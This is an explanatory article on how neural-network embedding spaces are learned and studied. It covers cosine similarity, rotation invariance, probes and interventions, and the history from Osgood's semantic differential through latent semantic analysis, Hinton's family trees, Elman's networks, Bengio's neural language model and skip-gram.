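# Embedding spaces in neural networks: how they are learned and how their geometry is studied

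## What an embedding space is

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, such as a word, an image or a song. If all the lists have the same length, each one marks a point in a space. The embedding space is that space together with a way of measuring how similar two points are. Search engines and recommendation services use embeddings to find items that resemble each other. A language model first replaces each piece of text with an embedding, and each later stage of its computation produces more lists of numbers.

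In the 1950s, psychologists placed words in spaces with few dimensions, using rating scales with named ends as the axes. In a modern network, the numbers start out random and training adjusts them, so the axes have no names. Much of the research on embeddings investigates whether a concept like "plural" or "French" has a definite place in the space, what shape that place has, and whether the network uses it. Most of the mathematics involved is taught in school, but here it is applied to more dimensions.

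### Vectors and angles

A vector here is an ordered list of numbers. Its dimension, usually written d, is the number of entries, and each position is one coordinate, or axis. The vector (0.8, 0.6) has dimension 2, and one can draw it as an arrow from the origin to the point 0.8 to the right and 0.6 up. A vector with 1,024 coordinates cannot be drawn this way, but the same formulas for lengths and angles apply.

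The inner product of two vectors multiplies their matching coordinates and adds up the results:

v · w = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v_d w_d

It comes out large when both vectors have large values in the same places. The length of a vector, written |v|, is the square root of v · v, which is Pythagoras' theorem in d dimensions. As a measure of similarity the inner product has a flaw, because long vectors get large inner products with almost everything. Cosine similarity removes the flaw by dividing by both lengths:

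cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) represent a word by how often "pie", "data" and "computer" appear near it in Wikipedia. The vector for "cherry" is (442, 8, 2), for "digital" (5, 1683, 1670) and for "information" (5, 3982, 3325). The vector for "information" is more than twice as long as the one for "digital" because "information" appears more often near these words. Cosine similarity does not depend on vector length. It is 0.996 for "information" and "digital", and 0.018 for "information" and "cherry". Cosine is by far the most common measure of similarity in the field, although some ways of training embeddings leave its value undetermined.

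Another common tool is principal component analysis, which begins by subtracting the average from a set of points so that they are centered on the origin. The first principal component is the direction along which the points spread out most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. To look at a space of a thousand dimensions, researchers often plot only the first two or three components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes how the linguist Jeffrey Elman did this in 1991 with the internal states of a small network, following their path as the network processed a sentence word by word. Such a plot leaves out whatever lies in the other dimensions, so it matters how much of the total spread the plotted components account for.

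### Turning the space

Suppose a network maps three words to these vectors: cat = (0.8, 0.6), dog = (0.6, 0.8) and car = (−0.6, 0.8). All three have length 1, so the inner product of any two equals the cosine of the angle between them. For cat and dog it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. For cat and car it is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, and for dog and car it is 0.28.

The first coordinate is positive for both animals and negative for the car, so it may measure how animal-like a thing is. Rotating the whole space by 90 degrees anticlockwise turns every (x, y) into (−y, x), which moves this pattern to the second coordinate.

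| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| dog | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| car | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

Every coordinate has changed, but the cosine is still 0.96 for cat and dog and 0 for cat and car. The first coordinate, the supposed animal axis, is now negative for all three words, so its sign no longer separates the animals from the car. The pair (−0.6, 0.8), which represented the car, now represents the cat. Comparing raw coordinates between two separately built spaces therefore makes no sense, even when the spaces contain exactly the same relations.

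When the points are rotated, their principal components rotate with them. The first component of these three words lies about 5 degrees off the horizontal axis before the rotation and about 5 degrees off the vertical axis afterwards. It accounts for about 99 percent of the spread in both cases.

A quarter turn only swaps the two axes and flips a sign, so the animal axis moves but does not disappear. A smaller turn blends the coordinates, and in many dimensions the blending is severe. With d = 1,024, a typical rotation spreads a value of 1 from a single axis over all the axes, with roughly 1/32 on each. Even this does not change the cosines, so the similarities between items can carry meaning even if no single coordinate does.

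In some spaces, each axis measures a named property. For example, people can rate words for pleasantness, intensity of emotion and degree of control, three dimensions that go back to work by the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues in 1957. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, "heartbreak" scores 2.5, 5.7 and 3.6 on these scales, and "courageous" scores 8.0, 5.5 and 7.4. The 2.5 is meaningful by itself, because it shows that people find heartbreak unpleasant. Rotating this space would preserve every cosine, but the axes would no longer match their labels. A learned space has no such labels, and Jurafsky and Martin write that its 50 to 1,000 dimensions lack a clear interpretation.

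### The table and how training moves its rows

The simplest way to represent words for a network is a one-hot code, in which each word has its own coordinate, set to 1 while all the others are 0. With a vocabulary of cat, dog and car, the code for dog is (0, 1, 0). One-hot codes don't capture any similarity between words, since the codes for any two different words have cosine 0, and dog is as far from cat as from car.

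Now stack the three learned vectors as the rows of a matrix E and multiply the code for dog by it:

(0, 1, 0) E = 0 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8)

The zeros in the one-hot code cancel every row of the table except the one for dog, so the multiplication returns the vector for dog. An ordinary neural network layer also multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable weights, so an embedding table is such a layer with one-hot codes as its input. The textbook chapter *Neural Models for Sequences* describes the same fact in terms of the layer's units: a one-hot input selects one weight for each unit, and those weights together are the word's embedding. In practice, the software skips the multiplication and fetches the row directly.

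These tables can be very large. The teaching chapter *Embeddings* describes Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model whose table has about 248,320 rows of 1,024 numbers each. Those 254 million numbers make up nearly a third of the model, and all of them started as random values.

The table is a layer, so gradient descent trains it like any other layer. The network produces an output for an example, and a formula called the loss measures how wrong that output is. Gradient descent then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, moves each weight slightly that way, and repeats the process with the next example. If a word does not occur in an example, its row is multiplied by 0, so the row does not affect the output through this layer and does not change.

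A simple method from 2013 called skip-gram shows what happens to the rows that do move. The task is to estimate whether a word with vector c occurs near a word with vector w. The estimate is σ(c · w), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the account that Jurafsky and Martin give, one step of gradient descent changes w as follows, with η for the size of the step:

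- if c did occur nearby: w becomes w + η (1 − σ(c · w)) c
- if c is a word picked at random: w becomes w − η σ(c · w) c

Suppose the row for cat is w = (0.8, 0.6) and the context vector is c = (−0.6, 0.8), which comes from a second table that skip-gram keeps for context words. Their inner product is 0, so the estimated probability that the pair is a real co-occurrence is 0.5. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, a real co-occurrence moves the row for cat to (0.77, 0.64) and raises the inner product to 0.05. If c was a random word, the row moves to (0.83, 0.56) and the inner product falls to −0.05. The factor multiplying c shrinks as the estimate improves, so a row that already gives accurate estimates hardly moves.

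The rows for cat and dog end up close even though this procedure never compares the two words. Both words appear in much the same contexts, so the same context vectors repeatedly move both rows in the same directions.

### From tokens to scores in a transformer

Most of the networks relevant here are transformers, the standard design for large language models. A transformer processes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each numbered in a fixed vocabulary. Each token's number selects a row of the embedding table. In the simplest version, the network adds a second learned vector for the token's position in the text, so that it can distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

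The vector then enters what researchers call the residual stream, a running vector of dimension d at each token position. The original transformer used d = 512. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds its result back in, in two steps. An attention block computes, for each position, a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones, and adds a weighted mixture of vectors derived from them. This is the only place where information passes from one token to another. A feed-forward block then treats each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that takes it into a larger space (2,048 dimensions in the original design), sets negative values to zero, and multiplies by another matrix to come back to 512. As Jurafsky and Martin note, language models stack anywhere from 12 to 96 or more such layers. If h₀ is the vector that enters, the stream after layer ℓ is

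h_ℓ = h₀ + (everything that the attention and feed-forward blocks of layers 1 to ℓ have added)

To predict the next token, the network multiplies the final vector at the last position by another matrix, the unembedding, which stores one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The inner product of the final vector with each stored vector gives that token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Many models reuse the embedding table as the unembedding. Each row then represents its token in the input and is also used to score that token as a possible next token. Because every token in the vocabulary is scored at each prediction, each training step adjusts all the rows, not just those of the tokens in the text.

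The additive design gives the stream the same dimension at every layer, so one can apply the final multiplication to the vector at any layer, as if that layer were the last. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) uses this to translate vectors from the middle of a network into scores over the vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin explain that the stream mostly represents the current token in the early layers and usually represents the next token in the highest layers.

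Whether a single axis can be meaningful depends on the part of the transformer. If someone rotated every vector in the residual stream and adjusted every connected matrix to match, every score would stay the same, apart from some details of how the network rescales its vectors. The architecture therefore gives no reason for a concept to line up with an axis there. The axes do matter in the hidden space inside the feed-forward block, because negative values are set to zero one coordinate at a time. This leaves the original vector for cat, (0.8, 0.6), unchanged but turns the rotated version, (−0.6, 0.8), into (0, 0.8). Researchers say that such a space has a privileged basis, and Barez and colleagues point out that a single neuron there may meaningfully represent a concept. In practice, some coordinates in the residual stream also stand out, which the rotation argument does not predict. In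 *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent.

The rows of the embedding table and the network's activations are different kinds of vector. The rows are fixed once training ends, so "bank" has the same row in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. An activation is a vector that the network computes at some layer for one particular input. The activation at "bank" can differ between the two sentences because attention has mixed in the surrounding words. For a ten-token sentence, a 12-layer model does ten table lookups but produces 130 residual-stream vectors, counting the ten that enter the first layer. Many papers call activations "contextual embeddings", which blurs the difference. Studying activations does not change the model. For example, *Causal Tongue-Tie*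 (2026) studies the activation at the last token of the prompt, from which the model must produce its answer, and leaves all the weights at their released values.

### Probes and interventions

Because concepts need not lie along axes, researchers usually look for them with a probe, a simple model trained to predict a concept from activations. They collect activations for many inputs, label each input (for example, by whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural), fit the probe to some of them and check its accuracy on the rest. A linear probe consists of a direction u and a threshold, and it predicts that the concept is present if the inner product u · h with the activation h exceeds the threshold. For the three words above, u = (1, 0) with a threshold of 0 separates the animals from the car. After the rotation, u = (0, 1) does so equally well, and refitting the probe would find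 it. A space has many more directions than axes, so it might represent more concepts than it has dimensions.

Researchers have reason to keep probes simple, because a large enough probe could compute the concept itself from other information in the activation. For example, a probe trained on the activations for two numbers might learn to add them, whether or not the language model ever does.

Because a probe is separate from the language model, even a simple and accurate one shows only that the information is in the activation, not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a main limitation of the method. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the activation h, running the rest of the network, and checking whether the output changes as predicted. One can add a multiple of the concept's direction u to strengthen or weaken the concept,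 or subtract the part of h that lies along u, which leaves h − (u · h) u when u has length 1.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a case where evidence from probing conflicted with evidence from intervention. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head on strings of nested brackets of many types, in which each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. A probe could predict depth, the number of brackets currently open, from the residual stream with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task, but removing the directions the probe had found did not lower accuracy at all. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for a random link.

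Further tests by Sharma and colleagues suggest that the same directions help to compute that crucial attention link, so the network may use depth at one point and not need it at another. It would therefore be too strong to call depth readable but unused. These networks are very small by current standards, but the same gap between what probes can read and what interventions change appears in far larger models. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, two models that handle both images and text. Probes given the whole activation are nearly perfect in both. Intervening along a single direction has a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B, but in BAGEL the effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and interventions on a larger set of directions are not selective there either.

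Interventions can also mislead. Removing the direction (1, 0) from the original vectors for dog and car turns both into (0, 0.8). Later layers could then no longer distinguish the two words at all, so a change in the output would not prove that the network had been using the difference between animals and vehicles in particular. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore proposes measuring an intervention's completeness, which is how thoroughly it changes the target concept, and its selectivity, which is how well it avoids changing anything else. Even an intervention that did well on both measures would not show that the direction is unique. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction that controls whether a chatbot refuses a request. The model may also represent refusal in other layers, or in shapes that are not straight lines, and an experiment on one direction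 would not reveal them.

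## From axes chosen by people to axes found by a procedure, 1957 to 1997

### Spaces with named axes

The earliest spaces of word meaning were easy to interpret because people had chosen the axes. In a 1957 book on measuring meaning, Charles Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum described a technique they named the semantic differential. Volunteers rate a word on scales between opposite adjectives, such as sweet–bitter, fair–unfair or warm–cold. Their average ratings form a vector for the word, with one coordinate per scale.

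Many of the scales overlap. A word that people place near "fair" will often end up near "sweet" and "beautiful" too. Osgood's group dealt with this by factor analysis, which starts from the correlations between scales and looks for a few underlying quantities, or factors, that could account for them. With three factors, the model for a word's rating on scale j is

rating_j ≈ a_j1 f₁ + a_j2 f₂ + a_j3 f₃

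Each word has its own f values, which are the same for every scale. The a values, or loadings, show how strongly each scale depends on each factor. A researcher then names each factor after the scales with the highest loadings on it. Three factors appeared repeatedly: evaluation (good–bad), potency (strong–weak) and activity (active–passive). Evaluation accounted for most of the variation, and the group found the same three factors in dozens of cultures. Researchers have since found them in language models.

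A procedure was therefore already in use in 1957, but it could only combine scales that people had written. Later researchers who used other scales found more factors, including typicality (regular–rare) and complexity (complex–simple). The three original factors mostly capture how people feel about a thing, so two things that people find equally pleasant, weak and passive get the same vector, even if they have nothing else in common.

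Document retrieval needed many more axes. Salton, Wong and Yang (1975), in *A Vector Space Model for Automatic Indexing*, gave each index term an axis of its own. If a collection has t terms, document i is the vector

D_i = (d_i1, d_i2, …, d_it)

where d_ij is the weight of term j in the document. A search request is a vector of the same kind, and the inner product or the angle between the two vectors measures how well they match. Later writers often cite this paper as the origin of the whole vector space model of search. In fact the model took shape over a longer period, and the paper is mainly about which terms make good axes.

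Salton and colleagues judged a term by whether adding it spreads the documents apart. In 425 articles on world affairs from *Time* magazine, the best of 7,569 terms was "Buddhist" and the worst was "new". Terms that occur in nearly every document are poor axes because they make all documents look alike. One remedy is to multiply a term's count in a document by its inverse document frequency,

IDF_k = ⌈log₂ n⌉ − ⌈log₂ d_k⌉ + 1

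where n is the number of documents, d_k is the number that contain term k, and the brackets mean rounding up. In a collection of 424 documents, a term found in 4 of them gets 9 − 2 + 1 = 8, and a term found in 400 gets 9 − 9 + 1 = 1. This weighting improved precision, the share of returned documents that are relevant, by about 14 percent on average compared with plain counts.

With named axes, one can see why two documents match by looking at the coordinates they share, but someone has to know the right features beforehand. Synonyms are a particular problem. "Car" and "automobile" have separate, perpendicular axes, so a search for one has an inner product of 0 with a document that uses only the other. People often use different words for the same thing. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990), in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, cite earlier work in which two people chose the same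 main keyword for a well-known object less than 20 percent of the time.

Salton and colleagues tried to address the problem by grouping rare terms with similar meanings into thesaurus classes, each with a single axis. They had already joined very common terms into phrases, and this alone improved precision by 39 percent on a medical collection. Adding the thesaurus raised the improvement to 50 percent. On the other two collections, in aerodynamics and world affairs, it added only one percentage point. A person or another program also has to work out which words are similar.

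### One unit per concept, or many

In the 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart describe two ways a neural network's units can represent concepts. In a local (or localist) code, each concept has its own unit. In a distributed code, each concept is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many concepts. One-hot codes are local, and so are Salton's axes if each term is treated as a concept.

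The chapter's main argument for distributed codes is that they generalize automatically. A person who learns that chimpanzees like onions will probably think it more likely that gorillas do too. A small example shows how a network can produce the same effect. Five units represent apes. The first two are active for every ape, and each of the others is active for one species. An output unit for "likes onions" computes the inner product w · x of its weights w with an animal's pattern x, and all its weights start at 0. The network stores the fact that chimpanzees like onions by adding the chimpanzee pattern to w, and the fact that gibbons dislike them by subtracting the gibbon pattern.

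| Animal | Pattern | Score after the chimpanzee fact | Score after the gibbon fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| chimpanzee | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| gorilla | (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| gibbon | (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | −1 |

The first fact raises the score for gorillas because their pattern overlaps with the chimpanzee pattern. The second fact cancels that increase, and the liking for onions now depends on the one unit that only chimpanzees activate. With one-hot codes, each fact would change a single weight, and the score for gorillas would stay at 0 throughout.

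The same overlap does harm when the items are unrelated, because storing one fact then disturbs others. Hinton and colleagues also concede that local codes are easier to understand, at least for the network's builder, but warn that this understanding can be illusory. Elman (1991) raises another drawback of local codes in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*. If a network has one unit for each grammatical role, its builder must decide in advance how many subjects and objects a sentence may contain, although language sets no such limit.

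In the ape example, I-like-onions facts spread sensibly only because the patterns were well chosen.

 Someone had to know beforehand that chimpanzees and gorillas are alike, which brings back the old difficulty with named axes.

### Hinton's family trees

Geoffrey Hinton, then at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a network to find such patterns itself. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people each. The trees have the same structure, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. Together they contain 104 facts of the form (person 1, relationship, person 2). The 12 relationships are father, mother, husband, wife, son, daughter, uncle, aunt, brother, sister, nephew and niece.

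The network's task is to produce person 2 from the other two items. It has 24 input units for person 1 and 12 for the relationship, both in one-hot code, so the input gives no hint that any two people are alike. The signal then passes through these layers:

- 6 units for the person and, separately, 6 for the relationship
- 12 units that combine the two groups
- 6 units that prepare the answer
- 24 output units, one for each possible person 2

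For the input "Colin" and "aunt", two output units should be active, because Colin has two aunts. The weights from the 24 person inputs to their 6 units form an embedding table with 24 rows and 6 columns. Each of these units then applies the squeezing function σ to its total input. There are too few units for each person to have their own, so people have to share them.

Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts by backpropagation, which works backward from the output layer to compute how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The weights started at random values between −0.3 and 0.3 and changed after each sweep through the facts. After 1,500 sweeps, the network's outputs were correct for all 100 facts, with every right answer above 0.8 and every wrong one below 0.2.

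Hinton then looked at the weights from the people to their 6 units. Unit 1 mainly separated the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encoded generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and unit 6 encoded branch of the family. None of this information was in the input. Encoding it let the later layers apply general rules in place of separate facts, such as the rule that a person's aunt has the same nationality and belongs to the generation above. Most units other than unit 1 ignored nationality, so each English person's code was very similar to that of the Italian counterpart, and what the network learned about one family also helped with the other.

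No unit encoded the sex of person 1, although it is one of the first things people would mention about a relative. Hinton's explanation is that each of the 12 relationship words already determines the sex of person 2. An aunt is a woman whether she is Colin's or Charlotte's. One of the 6 relationship units predicted only the sex of person 2. If the facts had included "spouse", the sex of person 1 would have helped to determine the answer, and the network would have been more likely to encode it. The features a network learns therefore depend on its task and can leave out things that matter to people.

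To test generalization, Hinton trained the network twice from different random weights and tested it each time on the 4 remaining facts. An answer counted as correct if the right output was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. One run got all 4 right and the other got 3. Simple associations between people could not have produced this, because in training the person in each test question had appeared only with other answers, never with the correct one. Still, eight answers are very little evidence, and Hinton presents the network as a demonstration that such learning is possible.

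Hinton made the units easier to interpret by shrinking each weight by 0.2 percent after every update, so that only weights that helped to reduce the error stayed large. Without this shrinkage, the network needed just 573 sweeps to reach negligible error. Even with it, Hinton interpreted only three of the six person units.

### Elman's word predictor

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, applied the same idea to sentences. He trained a network to predict the next word in a stream of more than 27,000 words, which joined 10,000 two- and three-word sentences with no breaks between them. A program generated the sentences from templates such as "human, verb of eating, food". Each of the 29 words in the vocabulary was entered as a one-hot code, so nothing in the input marked a word as a noun or a verb.

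The network had 150 hidden units, which received the current word and a copy of their own previous activity, so the hidden state at "boy" could depend on the words before it. Many words can follow a phrase like "the boy saw", so the next word is often impossible to predict exactly. Elman therefore compared the outputs with how often each word followed in the same context. After six passes through the stream, the average cosine between the outputs and these frequencies was 0.916.

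Elman then froze the weights, ran the stream through once more and averaged the hidden states for each word. A clustering procedure joined the closest vectors into groups, and the closest groups into larger ones, until all 29 words formed a single tree. The tree first split into verbs and nouns. The verbs then split by whether they need an object, and the nouns into animate and inanimate. Among the animate nouns, humans were separate from animals, and large animals from small ones. These groups came only from the order of the words. Elman quotes the psychologist Jay McClelland, who compared this task to trying to learn a language by listening to the radio.

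Elman then replaced "man" with an invented word, "zog", gave it a new one-hot code, and ran the sentences through the network without further training. In the resulting tree, "zog" appeared where "man" had been.

Tony Plate pointed out to Elman a weakness in the averaging step. Hidden states depend heavily on the preceding words, and words of the same class follow similar words, so their averages could be close even in a network that had learned nothing. The same objection applies to the result for "zog". Elman responded by clustering all the individual hidden states without averaging, and reported that the tree kept its shape and that no occurrence of a word appeared in another word's branch. This rules out averaging as the source of the groups, but comparing the network with an untrained one would test more directly how much the training contributed.

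Elman's evidence that the network distinguishes nouns from verbs comes from the distances between vectors. He did not try to name the 150 units. He writes that a single unit may mean nothing in isolation and that the meaning is in the whole pattern.

### Latent semantic analysis

Meanwhile, document retrieval researchers found a way to learn axes without training a network. Deerwester and colleagues started from Salton's kind of table and treated the words in it as unreliable evidence of a document's topic. Suppose "access" and "retrieval" each occur in 100 documents, and 95 of the documents with "access" also contain "retrieval". The other five are probably about retrieval too, even though the word happens not to appear in them. Their method, latent semantic analysis (LSA), uses such patterns across the whole table at once.

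The method begins with a table X that has a row for each word and a column for each passage of text. Each cell holds the number of times the word occurs in the passage. In *A Solution to Plato's Problem*, Landauer and Dumais (1997) built such a table from 30,473 encyclopedia articles, usually using the whole article or its first 2,000 characters as the passage. The table had 60,768 rows, one for each word that occurred in at least two passages.

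The next step is to weight the counts. Landauer and Dumais replaced each count f with

ln(1 + f) / H, where H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of the word's occurrences that fall in a given passage, and the sum runs over all passages. The logarithm reduces the effect of repetition within a passage. Two occurrences in one passage contribute ln 3 ≈ 1.10, while one occurrence in each of two passages contributes 2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39. H is the word's entropy, which is high for words spread evenly over many passages. A word that occurs once in each of 1,000 passages has an entropy of about 6.9, compared with 1.4 for one that occurs once in each of four. Dividing by H reduces the influence of words that are poor clues to the topic.

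Singular value decomposition, or SVD, then splits the table into three matrices:

X = T S D′

T has a row for each word, D has a row for each passage, and the prime means that D is turned on its side. The columns of T have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, as are those of D. S contains only a list of positive numbers, the singular values, in order of size. Written out for a single cell, this says

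x_ij = s₁ t_i1 d_j1 + s₂ t_i2 d_j2 + …

so the table is a sum of patterns, each of which combines one value per word with one value per passage. The first pattern reproduces as much of the table as any single pattern can, the second does the same for what is left, and so on. The method is closely related to principal component analysis, but it does not have to subtract the average first.

The last step keeps the k largest singular values and sets the rest to 0. No other table built from k patterns is closer to the original, measured by the sum of squared differences. Each word is now a row of k numbers in TS, and the cosine between two rows measures how similar the words are. Landauer and Dumais kept about 300 dimensions, down from 30,473 numbers per word.

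Deerwester and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. It uses nine titles of technical memos, five about people using computers and four about the mathematics of graphs, and the 12 words that occur in more than one title. "Human" and "user" never appear in the same title, so their cosine in the original table is 0. But both occur with "interface", "computer", "system" and "EPS", the name of a computer system. When SVD reduces the table to two dimensions, the cosine between "human" and "user" rises to 0.89, while the cosine between "human" and "trees" falls from 0 to −0.33.

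This improves searches. Matching words for the query "human computer interaction" finds three of the five titles about computer use but misses the two that share no word with it. In the two-dimensional space, the query is the rescaled average of the vectors for "human" and "computer". All five titles have a cosine of at least 0.9 with it, and none of the four about graphs does. However, Deerwester and colleagues chose these titles so that two dimensions would be enough, and for real collections they used 50 to 100. LSA also gives each word only one vector, so "chip" has the same vector whether it means a computer chip or a potato chip.

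### The synonym test

Landauer and Dumais tested their 300-dimensional space on 80 questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, an exam for people who want to study in English. Each question gives a word and asks which of four others is closest in meaning. The program chose the one with the highest cosine with the given word. Six questions depended on words missing from the encyclopedia. For each of these, they gave the program a quarter of a point, the expected score from guessing.

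The program scored 51.5 out of 80 (64.4 percent), and a large sample of applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries averaged 51.6 (64.5 percent). With only 80 questions, chance could produce a difference of several points, so the near-exact tie is partly luck. The result is still strong for a method that ignores word order and has no source of information about the world except text. When applicants answered wrongly, they tended to choose the wrong answers with higher cosines (correlation 0.44).

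The number of dimensions had a large effect on the scores. The scores are corrected for guessing, so random answers would get 0 and the 64.4 percent becomes 52.5.

| Dimensions kept | Score, corrected for guessing |
|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 13% |
| around 300 | 45–53% |
| all 30,473 | 16% |

Landauer and Dumais point out that Osgood's tradition had also used two or three dimensions. The 13 percent is not a score for Osgood's method, because the data came from an encyclopedia rather than from ratings, but it suggests that a handful of axes cannot represent much vocabulary. The full table fails for a different reason. People often use only one of two synonyms in a passage, so the rows for "overweight" and "corpulent" may have few passages in common.

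Landauer and Dumais explain why discarding information can help by comparing it to drawing a map from rough estimates. Suppose someone judges that house A is 5 units from house B and 5 from house C, and that B and C are 8 apart. If all three stand on one straight road, the longest distance must equal the sum of the other two, so the estimates cannot all be right, and 4.5, 4.5 and 9 is a sensible correction. Restricting the number of dimensions makes many noisy estimates consistent in the same way. If the road is curved, the correction makes the estimates less accurate, which is why too few dimensions also hurt. Landauer and Dumais acknowledge that chance may have affected the results because they tried many settings on the same 80 questions, but scores were high over a fairly broad range around 300 dimensions.

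Landauer and Dumais also investigated how much a passage contributes to LSA's knowledge of words it does not contain. In some runs they replaced test words with nonsense words in a controlled number of passages, and they varied the total amount of text. Scores rose with both the number of these passages and the amount of text. They fitted a curve to these results and estimated that one paragraph would add 0.05 words to a seventh grader's vocabulary through the words in it and 0.15 through its effect on all other words. At 50 paragraphs a day, this comes to about 10 new words a day, close to the 10 to 15 that American children of that age learn. The figure depends on assumptions about what children read, and a similar rate does not show that children learn the way LSA does. For LSA, though, the estimate implies that about three quarters of the gain from a paragraph comes from its effect on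 words it does not contain.

### Why some axes could be read

Although LSA is computed with matrices, Landauer and Dumais also describe it as a network with one unit for each word, several hundred units in the middle and one unit for each passage. Like the 24 people in Hinton's network, the 60,768 words have to pass through a layer with far fewer units.

The middle layer of LSA is purely linear, however, so it has no privileged basis, much like the residual stream of a transformer. SVD chooses axes at right angles to each other, ranked by how much of the table each one reproduces. Topics in real text don't come in such an order or at such angles, so a single axis tends to mix several of them. The nine memo titles are an exception because they cover two topics that barely overlap. The first axis has its largest values for "system" and "user", and the second for "graph" and "trees".

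Hinton's layers have a privileged basis because σ acts on each unit separately. The family trees also contain only a few clear-cut distinctions, which makes a unit's role easier to recognize. Elman's hidden units were nonlinear too, but he found the word classes by comparing whole vectors.

Psychologists who use factor analysis often rotate their factors until each one lines up with a few of the original scales and is easy to name. Deerwester and colleagues chose not to do this, writing, "We make no attempt to interpret the underlying factors." They wanted better search results, and the cosines were enough for that.

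## Word vectors learned by prediction, 2003 to 2014

Elman's network learned word classes by predicting the next word, but he trained it on program-generated sentences with a vocabulary of 29 words. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) applied the same idea to real text with a vocabulary of about 17,000 words. The researchers wanted a better language model, a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word. Speech recognition and translation programs already relied on such models.

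### A table trained together with the predictor

Most language models at the time were n-gram models, which are built from counts of word sequences. A trigram model (n = 3) estimates the probability of "bedroom" after "in the" by dividing the number of times "in the bedroom" occurs in the training text by the number of times "in the" occurs. A longer context would help, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ ten-word sequences, and nearly all the ten-word sequences in a new text will be missing from the training text. When a sequence is missing, n-gram models fall back on shorter ones, so in effect they build sentences from fragments of two or three words.

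Counts of this kind also ignore similarity between words. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model trained on the sentence "The cat is walking in the bedroom". The model should then assign a higher probability to "A dog was running in a room", because each word has much the same role as its counterpart. But the two sentences share only the word "in", so the trigram counts from one don't help predict the other.

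The neural model has an embedding table C with one row of m numbers for each word, where m was between 30 and 100. To predict a word, the network looks up the rows for the preceding n − 1 words and joins them end to end into one long vector x. It then computes a score for every word in the vocabulary,

y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The function tanh squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1, and training adjusts all the other letters in the formula (some versions leave out Wx). It adjusts C too, by changing the rows of the context words in whatever direction makes the actual next word more probable. The same table serves every position in the context, so an update to the row for "dog" affects predictions wherever "dog" occurs.

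"Cat" and "dog" tend to come before the same words, so training moves their rows to similar places. Because the rest of the network is a smooth function of those rows, a small change in the input changes the probabilities only slightly. If training raises the probability of the cat sentence, it therefore also raises the probability of the same sentence with "dog". The example has two similar words to choose from at six of its seven positions, so training on one sentence raises the probability of 63 others.

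Bengio and colleagues compared models by perplexity, the geometric average of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next word. The neural model scored 252 on the Brown corpus, a varied collection of English texts with about 1.2 million words. This is the perplexity of a model that always guesses among 252 equally likely words. The best n-gram model scored 312, or 24 percent higher. The gap was smaller on Associated Press news, with 14 million words for training, where the neural model scored 109 and the best n-gram model 117.

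Both neural scores come from averaging the network's predictions with those of a trigram model. Without the trigram model, the best network scored 268 on the Brown corpus, still much better than every n-gram model in the comparison. The network also improved when its context grew from two words to four, while the n-gram models hardly changed.

Bengio and colleagues also tried fixing each word's vector in advance, using the first principal components of its co-occurrence frequencies with nearby words, much as LSA does with passages. They report that this failed but give no figures. Learning the vectors along with the predictor worked but was slow. Five passes through the news text took about three weeks on 40 processors. Roughly 99.7 percent of the arithmetic for each example went into computing the output scores, one for each of 17,964 words.

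### Skip-gram with negative sampling

A team at Google led by Tomas Mikolov greatly reduced the computation needed for training by dropping the language model and learning only the vectors. Skip-gram, the method in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), has no nonlinear hidden layer. It consists of two tables, one holding a vector w for each word and the other holding a vector c for the same word when it appears as the context of another. People usually keep only the first table after training. The software is called word2vec, and the name is now also used for the method.

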